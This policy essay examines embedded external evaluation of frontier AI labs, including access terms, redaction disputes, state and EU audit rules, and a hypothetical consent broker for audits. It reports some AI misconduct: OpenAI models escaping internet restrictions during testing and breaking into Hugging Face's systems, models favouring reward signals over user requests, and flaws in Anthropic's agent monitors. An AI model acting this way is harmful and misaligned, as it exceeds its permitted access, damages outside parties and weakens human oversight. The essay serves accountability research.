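Evaluators of closed models could do little without the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

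The evaluator Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a nearly finished model come too late. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on company procedures that nobody can test through an API, such as how staff respond to a warning.

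In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic examining part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems.

### Six days at OpenAI

The next placement came after OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behaviour.

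The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material for a small team to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Working on site therefore didn't guarantee the investigators better access to the model than an ordinary tester has. Without the model, they couldn't repeat the conditions of the incident to check their explanation of it. They could study records of what had happened, which they couldn't have seen through any API, but they depended on OpenAI for the infrastructure evidence they couldn't open themselves.

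### Pledges of employee-like access

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, whether or not its rivals did the same, according to the passage quoted by SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

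Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, a much weaker commitment.

Charnock and colleagues define employee-like access as roughly what a developer gives its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Suppose an evaluator with this access wants to check that a developer did not train its model to deceive. She could read the scoring rules used in training, ask the engineer who wrote them about the purpose of any unclear rule, and compare checkpoints from before and after the model trained on that rule. An outside tester without this access would have to guess that the rule existed and ask the developer about it in a questionnaire.

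Anthropic was the first to publish an agreement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and it had begun talking to Hugging Face.

Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It gave up any right to veto METR's reports but could require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, METR could publicly describe the redactions and say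 whether it thought they were justified, as long as it did not reveal the redacted content.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks.

The table compares the five placements, with dashes marking gaps.

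| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | — | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Interpretability researchers |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Models and data | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only; chain of thought; selected alignment tests; past transcripts | Model internals, examined with Goodfire's software |
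| Who rules on further requests | — | OpenAI, for interviews with staff not already approved | METR sets priorities within the agreed access | OpenAI | — |
| Payment | None | — | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | — |
| What the developer can redact | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
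| Publication | METR's own reports, with no veto | Two reports | — | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | Findings as the work proceeds |
| Appeal | — | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's executives and its foundation board's safety committee | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

Anthropic's terms come closest to what Amodei and Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It expects to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

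Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, defended the programme on X, saying OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an evaluator can see very sensitive material that is only a small part of what the company holds.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the accord it had signed with the White House and did not mention the pledge.

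Even so, two of the assignments at OpenAI concern the kind of evidence that METR could not get when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. One claim Apollo will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, which is very close to a claim that the developer did not train its model to deceive. Apollo's terms include access to relevant training data.

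Goodfire's assignment is less like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to debug training and make models safer. The public may benefit from this, but that is different from telling the public whether OpenAI's claims are true.

### Who may talk to whom

Documents rarely explain why they were written, so evaluators also need to talk to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, on what interviews add: "They tell you what you're missing." Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

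Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved beforehand. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to more people. This helps an evaluator who knows whom to ask for, but does little for a worried engineer who would rather her employer not know about the conversation.

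Apollo also faces limits on repeating what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that one training task rewarded a model for misleading its user. Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps by finding the task in the training data. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

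There is a reasonable case for this rule, because employees can be wrong about work outside their own team, and an unconfirmed remark could do a lot of damage in a public report. Its effect depends on what else the evaluator can access. An evaluator who can search the training data can work around a refusal, but one who sees only a small part of the data may not be able to.

OpenAI responded to such criticism by saying that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learned. The claim about standards is only partly true, because the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, had published minimum conditions for credible assessments. Transluce plans to use the forum's standard to document the conditions it worked under.

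### Models that never leave the building

Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about that model. This restriction resembles the confidentiality clause in OpenAI's 2025 contracts. It matters more now because developers increasingly use their strongest models for their own research, and the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were internal.

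Despite the rule, Transluce will give its full, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints about access or redactions there too. If the committee uses this information well, it could stop something dangerous. But outsiders would have to trust the committee, and Transluce couldn't tell the public what it found about the internal model, even if it found nothing wrong.

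Transluce secured the right to report which requests for further access OpenAI approved and which it declined. OpenAI still decides every request, but Transluce can make the refusals public. A similar right would have been useful in June, when METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol showed what OpenAI had provided but not what an evaluator with more bargaining power might have got.

### A finding without its evidence

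The first major result of the new access came from METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. This was about 28 person-weeks of work, compared with three for the March pilot. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the company's use of AI.

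METR measured progress with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

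An outsider could have estimated some of this acceleration from the scores of released models, but would have found it harder to explain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not account for the acceleration. METR could check this because Anthropic had shown it the company's figures. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

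In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot examine it. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

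These redactions matter more because the hidden evidence doesn't point clearly one way. METR explained that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to put it together. Another expert might have reached a different figure from the same evidence, but no other expert can do that analysis, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement about how to interpret it.

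The terms are also hard to reconcile with those Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic described its redaction rights as narrow and agreed beforehand, but METR stated that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report. The assessment began two months before the announcement, so an earlier agreement may have governed it. METR's next report should show which description is accurate.

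### What METR saw in the private report

The strongest evidence for deep access comes from a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic published a risk report in August and let METR read a longer private version.

The public version gave the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

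The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was about it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research, which an outside evaluator reading only the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

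Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, has since requested the full METR report. Anthropic declined on 4 December because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason for withholding material from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee that can keep it confidential.

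Byrne's request tests Anthropic's explanation. If the company is worried only about rivals, a secure reading room for the committee should address most of its concern. A second refusal would suggest that Anthropic also wants to limit who can assess METR's conclusions, although it might just doubt that a parliamentary committee can keep the information confidential.

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

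*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the assignment of six Apollo evaluators, who would look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. They planned to study whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning.

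By early December, Apollo was publicly complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent it from reaching a definitive result.

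OpenAI replied, according to EconoTimes, that Apollo would be able to examine models, monitoring data and records of training, with computing power and help from OpenAI's staff. That doesn't address Meinke's complaint about how much of the training those records covered.

A model is trained in several stages, and any of them could reward deception. Records from one part of training can reveal a fault there but cannot rule out faults elsewhere. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what the scoring system seemed to reward over what users asked for. An evaluator who sees only one part of training may miss when such a change began or how far it went.

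Apollo had insisted on a contractual right to explain the limits of its access in public, and it used that right in this dispute, well before the end of the pilot. Readers of its two reports will know that a finding of no subversion may apply only to the part Apollo saw. Under the 2025 contracts, a tester would have needed OpenAI's approval even to publish that warning.

### What would fuller access look like?

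Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would prevent several of these disputes. Developers would have to give evaluators any further information they asked for, unless they had a specific reason to refuse and explained it. At OpenAI, by contrast, Transluce has to ask for anything outside the original agreement, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it.

The placements would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Developers now change their models and internal tools so often that a six-week assessment can be out of date by the time it is published. Serious incidents would prompt additional investigations. If the contracts and security checks were already in place, investigators could start sooner and would already know the company's systems, unlike a team brought in for six days after an incident.

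The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. One senior employee would be accountable for responding to the findings. If that failed, evaluators could go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government agency. The developer would also publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress, so that it could not acknowledge the findings and then ignore them.

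These terms would have drawbacks for developers. An evaluator who sits among engineers will overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off the premises, and making them wait before they join a competitor. Developers may also fear that evaluators will find something that leads to a lawsuit. Using standard contracts and assigning an employee to deal with the evaluators would save other employees time.

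Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, meat production and other industries, including banking, which Amodei cited in his pledge. Those precedents show that companies can tolerate inspectors, but not that an evaluator can understand a large training run. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that there may be too much material for a small team to handle, even if the developer gives it access to everything. Apollo's six evaluators could provide about 100 person-weeks over four months if they all worked full time. That is far more than anyone has had so far, but still little for the amount of data a leading developer produces.

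### What governments require

All placements so far depend on the developer's consent. SE Gyges objected in September that METR had no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". The terms announced in October are an improvement because they restrict what Anthropic can do to a report, but they do not make the placement a legal right.

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the US government that contained four commitments but no dates. The White House published the dates on 3 December, and *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By the end of the year, each company has to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards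 for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The commitments remain voluntary, and none of them sets a date for the auditor to finish. The commitments listed by Stan also don't give the auditor a right to see anything. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, 2026, and still be negotiating access throughout 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have both linked their existing evaluators to the accord, so they may need to do little more to meet the deadline.

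**State laws.** Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). Each developer must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the law's rules on access, retention and publication as applying to the audit's results.

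On these accounts, an Illinois auditor has a legal reason to ask for records but no express right to examine a model or its training data. To certify that a developer followed its procedures, the auditor will need to see how it applied them. The depth of the audit may depend largely on the developer's framework. If the framework promises a review of every scoring rule used in training, the auditor can ask for proof. If it promises only to "assess" models, the auditor has much less to check, so the law could unintentionally reward vague promises.

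California has passed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for organisations that verify AI companies' claims, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits. Virginia's HB 797 asks a state commission to study licensing and recommend legislation, which could come before legislators in early 2027. As the Transparency Coalition describes them, these laws regulate who may audit but don't require developers to show auditors anything. They could still help an intermediary by giving it an official list of auditors to admit.

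Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models for systemic risks, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They also agree to give those evaluators appropriate access, the term that the three access levels were meant to define. This comes closer to a right than anything in the White House accord, but signing is voluntary, and signatories answer to the European Commission for their compliance. An evaluator who gets only four days and basic API access can complain to the Commission, but has no right under the code to demand more.

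Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the clearest legal power to inspect a model. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act when the documents it has requested are not enough. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses can face the same fines as one that breaks the rule on training-data summaries.

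The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. An outside auditor could therefore examine a model that its developer would prefer to keep closed, but only if the Commission chose both the auditor and the case. The Act gives no such right to auditors hired by the developer or to those who want to investigate uninvited.

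## Would a consent broker work for AI audits?

Nobody appears to have published a design for a consent broker that would give auditors access to a developer's models and training data. The closest proposals are for consent brokers that supply data for building AI, or for audit intermediaries that would work differently from a consent broker.

### India's plans for AI data

India's Account Aggregators are part of the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a wider scheme for sharing data under recorded permissions. Its supporters are adapting it to AI. *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture*, by Sundaram, Vaswani and colleagues, proposes using it to share data for training machine learning models. iSPIRT, an Indian technology think tank, describes software for doing this in *DEPA-Training*, with examples such as finding brain tumours in MRI scans and predicting which borrowers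 will default. Another project runs trained models on private data, and iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* reports over 2 million such runs for financial firms' customers within two weeks.

These projects help developers obtain or use other people's data. None of them addresses an auditor's need to see what a developer already has.

Two research papers connect consent with auditing. *Data-Centric Design* (2024) suggests attaching consent receipts to training data so that auditors can check whether a developer used only data that people had agreed to share. *AuditMAI* (2024) considers a health-data platform that manages its users' consent, where an auditor might ask whether the platform checked that consent when it collected the data. In both, the auditor inspects the consent record, but the record does not grant the auditor access.

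Other proposals come closer to an intermediary for auditors. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body to accredit auditors and assign them to audits. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) suggests a cooperative platform to standardise how evaluators get access. Neither is built around a consent artefact, so the artefact below is hypothetical.

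### An audit request as a consent artefact

Suppose a developer claims that the final stage of its model's training, a round of reinforcement learning, did not reward the model for misleading users. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building evaluations around safety claims like this, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. A specific claim also gives the artefact a purpose, so both sides can check each request against that purpose.

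The auditor asks for activations and a slice of the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture and training procedure. The data would therefore not be enough without the activations, which in turn would not show what the training rewarded.

| Field | Terms of the audit | Nearest equivalent in a bank loan |
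|---|---|---|
| Parties | The developer, four named auditors and the broker | Customer, lender and aggregator |
| Purpose | Test the claim that the final training stage did not reward misleading answers | Assess a loan application |
| Model version | Hashes of the checkpoints from before and after that stage | The account the customer chose |
| Layers | Activations from any three hidden layers at a time | None |
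| Training data | Every scoring rule from the stage, and 3,000 of the model's attempts, which the broker picks at random | Six months of statements |
| Query limit | 5,000 prompts on each checkpoint | How often the lender may collect data |
| Duration | 30 working days, after which the auditors' accounts close automatically | Expiry date |
| What may leave | One score per prompt, summary tables, and up to 200 extracts of 100 words each, with a limit of 1 MB in total | Everything the customer agreed to share |
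| Logging | The broker keeps every query and result, and the developer sees only totals until the audit ends | A notice whenever someone uses the artefact |
| Withdrawal | The developer may suspend access for a listed security reason, and a panel rules within two working days | The customer may withdraw at any time |

The sample size determines what the auditors are likely to find. If the training rewarded a misleading answer in one of every 1,000 attempts, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. Reading the sample at five minutes per attempt would take 250 hours, or a little over three weeks for two people. The other two auditors could study the activations and the scoring rules.

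The export limit is more than enough for this work, since ten thousand scores at two bytes each take up 20 KB and the extracts take up about 120 KB. But it is far too small for anyone to smuggle out the weights.

A secure enclave could enforce several of these terms by rejecting a checkpoint with the wrong hash, counting queries and closing accounts on time. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar controls, including session logs, environments that block exports and credentials that expire automatically. But software can't reliably judge whether an extract reveals a trade secret, so the broker would also need expert staff.

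A strict limit in the purpose field would stop an auditor from pursuing dangers unrelated to her stated purpose. For example, while looking for rewarded deception, she might discover that the same training taught the model to help design a pathogen. The artefact should at least let her report this. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. This works well if the developer doesn't know, but the artefact should also name someone outside the company to tell, in case the developer knew and kept quiet.

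The auditors also need to be able to change which layers they examine. If each change required new consent, the developer would learn which layers looked suspicious and get another chance to refuse. The artefact therefore lets auditors switch layers freely, as long as they use no more than three at a time.

### Which parts of the Indian system carry over?

A standard request form would be an immediate improvement. Developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. If every developer used the same form, outsiders could see which ones had refused access to training data.

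It matters who writes the form. India's specifications came from the central bank's technology company, but OpenAI has drafted its own expectations for the people who assess it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that those expectations include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke a promise.

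Licensing could also carry over to AI audits. An intermediary that had already vetted an auditor's staff and security would not have to repeat the work for each new model. Brundage and colleagues propose a multi-tier accreditation programme with endorsements for specialities.

Licensing could favour organisations that are already well funded. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 evaluation projects in Africa and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. For one exercise in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote tests about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running any models. The study found that evaluators who designed tests but did not control the computing and model access they needed had at most partial independence. A broker that supplied secure computing could admit such groups,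 although they would then depend on the broker.

The broker's log would protect auditors as well as developers. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review the pattern of an evaluator's queries to catch attempts to reconstruct the model. A developer doing this could learn the auditor's secret tests, which is the privacy problem Bucknall and colleagues describe. The broker could review the queries instead and alert the developer only if it found signs of theft.

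India's Account Aggregators never need to read the bank statements they pass on, so encryption can prevent them from doing so. An audit broker could copy this separation only in part, because it has to read at least the extracts that auditors want to take away. It could limit its exposure by having one team manage permissions and another check outputs, and neither team would need access to the model's weights.

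### Where the analogy breaks down

India's rules work because they take the decision to share data away from the bank and give it to a customer who wants a loan. In an AI audit, the developer would both hold the data and be the one asked for consent, so it could refuse access, as India's banks could before the rules.

Some developers will want audits to help them sell their models, just as borrowers share their bank statements to get loans. A hospital might refuse to buy an unaudited model, and Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into government purchasing. But while a lender can turn down an applicant who won't share her statements, a developer that refuses an audit can keep selling its model unless customers or regulators treat the refusal as a bad sign. The broker should therefore publish refusals so that customers and regulators know about them.

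The right to withdraw is also more dangerous in an audit than in lending. It protects a borrower from a lender who keeps looking at her account, but a developer could use it to end an audit once the results started to look bad. Under the artefact above, the developer can only suspend access, and only for a listed reason such as a stolen password, which makes its permission closer to a binding contract than to consent. The 30-day clock should stop during a suspension so that the developer gains nothing by delaying. A developer that hosted the model could still cut off access, but the log would record when it did.

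An expiry date would be more effective with an audit broker than with Account Aggregators, which deliver copies that a lender can keep. The broker would leave the model's weights where they are and control what auditors can do with them, although this is harder to build. When their accounts close, the auditors would keep only what they remember and at most 1 MB of approved results.

Audits are also far less common than loans. The Indian system handled 36.8 million loans in a year, while METR's list of reports on AI models has 15 entries since March 2023. If a broker cost $10 million a year to run, that would be $250,000 per audit at 40 audits a year, compared with 27 cents per loan at India's volume. Audits also vary much more than loan checks, so a broker could standardise the contract and the security rules but not large parts of the investigation.

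### Whose consent counts for training data?

A bank statement mostly concerns the customer who agrees to share it, but training data can contain the work of millions of writers and personal details about people who never dealt with the developer. If the developer alone could consent for them, it could also cite their interests as a reason to refuse auditors access.

Rights holders have a legitimate interest in preventing further copying of their work, but an auditor who searches a novel for a leaked test question does them little harm if the text stays in a secure environment. Some licences may forbid a developer to show the material to anyone else, though developers could add an audit clause to future licences. Many rights holders are in court trying to get training data disclosed, so giving every one of them a veto over audits would be a strange way to protect them.

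Asking everyone who appears in the data for consent would be impossible. India's work on AI training has run into a related problem. Shekhar acknowledges in *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* that a draft DEPA handbook has raised doubts about whether individual consent alone can adequately protect people when their data train AI. Consent would work even worse for an audit. Someone whose medical notes ended up in a training set without permission would probably want an auditor to find those notes, but an auditor who needed consent for every record could not look at the records nobody had consented to.

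Trusted research environments offer a better precedent. The ONS doesn't ask each former apprentice for consent, but protects them through its controls on researchers. An audit artefact could similarly allow searches of the whole dataset while forbidding personal details in the extracts.

Chatbot conversations are a harder case, because developers could ask users for permission. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, allows exceptions to protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. These exceptions are reasonable, but a developer that trains on its users' conversations could stretch them to cover much of its fine-tuning data. It would be better to remove identifying details and let auditors read the rest inside the secure environment.

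### The bank examiner

Bank supervision is another model for inspecting a company that may not want to be inspected. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, stations examiners at the largest ones. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them. It pays fees to the agency, and these don't depend on what the examiners find.

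AI companies' embedded evaluators look similar but have no such power. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares them to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, who work for a regulator. METR and Apollo, however, work under agreements with the companies they assess.

An examiner's powers would solve the problem of consent, but they don't guarantee a good outcome. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had access and found serious faults, but they didn't make the bank fix them in time. Bank examination reports are also confidential. If an AI regulator kept its findings secret, it might make models safer, but the public would have little reason to believe they were safer.

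An examiner may also be less politically feasible in the United States than it used to be. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have newly constrained federal agencies' independence and expertise. This is part of its case for private auditors under government oversight.

The two financial models could be combined. A regulator could take the bank customer's place by authorising an audit on the public's behalf, and the developer would then have to provide what the artefact listed. The broker would check the auditor's credentials, keep the log and control exports. The European Commission could try this under Article 92 of the AI Act, which already lets it appoint independent experts and demand access, but only for its own investigations.

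### Who should run it?

An industry body could set up a broker quickly, but developers would then control who gets access. An association of auditors would have a different conflict of interest, because it would decide whether to admit its members' competitors.

A government laboratory is another option. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a service from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests developers' models on data nobody could have used in training. This protects the test questions and puts a public body in charge. But developers submit models voluntarily, and a fixed set of test data is a poor way to find out what a model's training rewarded.

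Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would go further by deciding which auditor gets which audit.

Having a neutral body assign auditors might do more for their independence than any consent artefact. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who softens a report because he wants to be invited back. Adan and colleagues cite similar concerns that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could end their access. If a neutral body assigned the work, an auditor who wrote a harsh report about one developer would still be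 eligible for the next audit.

The auditors would still need conflict-of-interest rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *Governance* page says Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. According to Adan and colleagues, it calls for:

- open-ended queries at a minimum, and ideally access to the model's internals
- enough time and computing power
- freedom for evaluators to choose their methods and present their own results.

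AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts. Bak-Coleman finds the conflict rules too loose. Evaluators must state on the checklist only whether their staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses recent jobs and pending offers. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the correct checklist answer was still "no". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures as evidence, so METR had not hidden the talks. The case suggests the checklist should change, but it doesn't show that the evaluator was biased.

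Ownership raises similar questions. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the stake alone would not rule out the assignment. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

A broker could require disclosures covering several years and keep auditors away from companies where they had recently worked or applied for jobs. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. The rules can't be too strict at first, though, because many people who know how to train a leading model learned at one of a few companies.

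### Who should pay?

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly work without payment from the developer, which protects them from one kind of pressure but leaves them dependent on donors. Bak-Coleman argues that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, tie many evaluators to the AI industry. Readers should know about those ties, even though they don't show that any particular report is wrong.

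Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls charitable funding unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes a common fund that developers would pay into, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Federation of American Scientists also wants developers to pay, through an opt-in fee. With pooled money, no developer directly pays its own auditor.

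Under both plans, a developer could stop contributing after a bad report. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for funding that would continue even when findings are unflattering, and a compulsory levy would provide this more reliably than donations or voluntary fees. The levy would also have to cover the broker's costs in years with few audits, because a broker that earned money only from completed audits would have a reason to keep developers happy.

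### Who settles disputes, and who is liable?

OpenAI's evaluators currently take most disputes through a procedure that OpenAI runs. Article 40's mediation process is more neutral but could take months. An audit broker would need a standing panel of technical and legal experts who could rule within, say, five working days. Even that would take a quarter of the 20 working days that the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

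Whether a consent broker worked would depend largely on what access auditors had while the panel deliberated. If access stopped during every dispute, a developer could delay the audit by objecting to everything. Auditors should therefore keep working on whatever nobody has challenged. If the panel misses its deadline, they should automatically get access to the disputed material, unless the objection concerns a serious security risk.

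Researchers widely support legal protection for auditors. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, reports that experts at a Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop called for it. Brundage and colleagues also want to protect good-faith auditors, provided the auditors follow established practice and the law leaves no "liability gap". Such a gap could arise if an auditor had immunity for an honest mistake and the developer used the clean audit to show that it had taken care. A person harmed by the model might then have nobody to sue. To avoid this, the developer should remain liable for its model whatever the audit found.

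A stolen model could be worth billions of dollars, which no non-profit auditor could repay and few insurers would cover. The best protection is a system in which neither the auditor nor the broker ever holds the model's weights. For smaller leaks, each party could then be liable for what it controls, so the host would answer for a breach of the enclave, the auditor for a shared password, and the broker for an export it should have stopped.

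### What RUSI's framework leaves out

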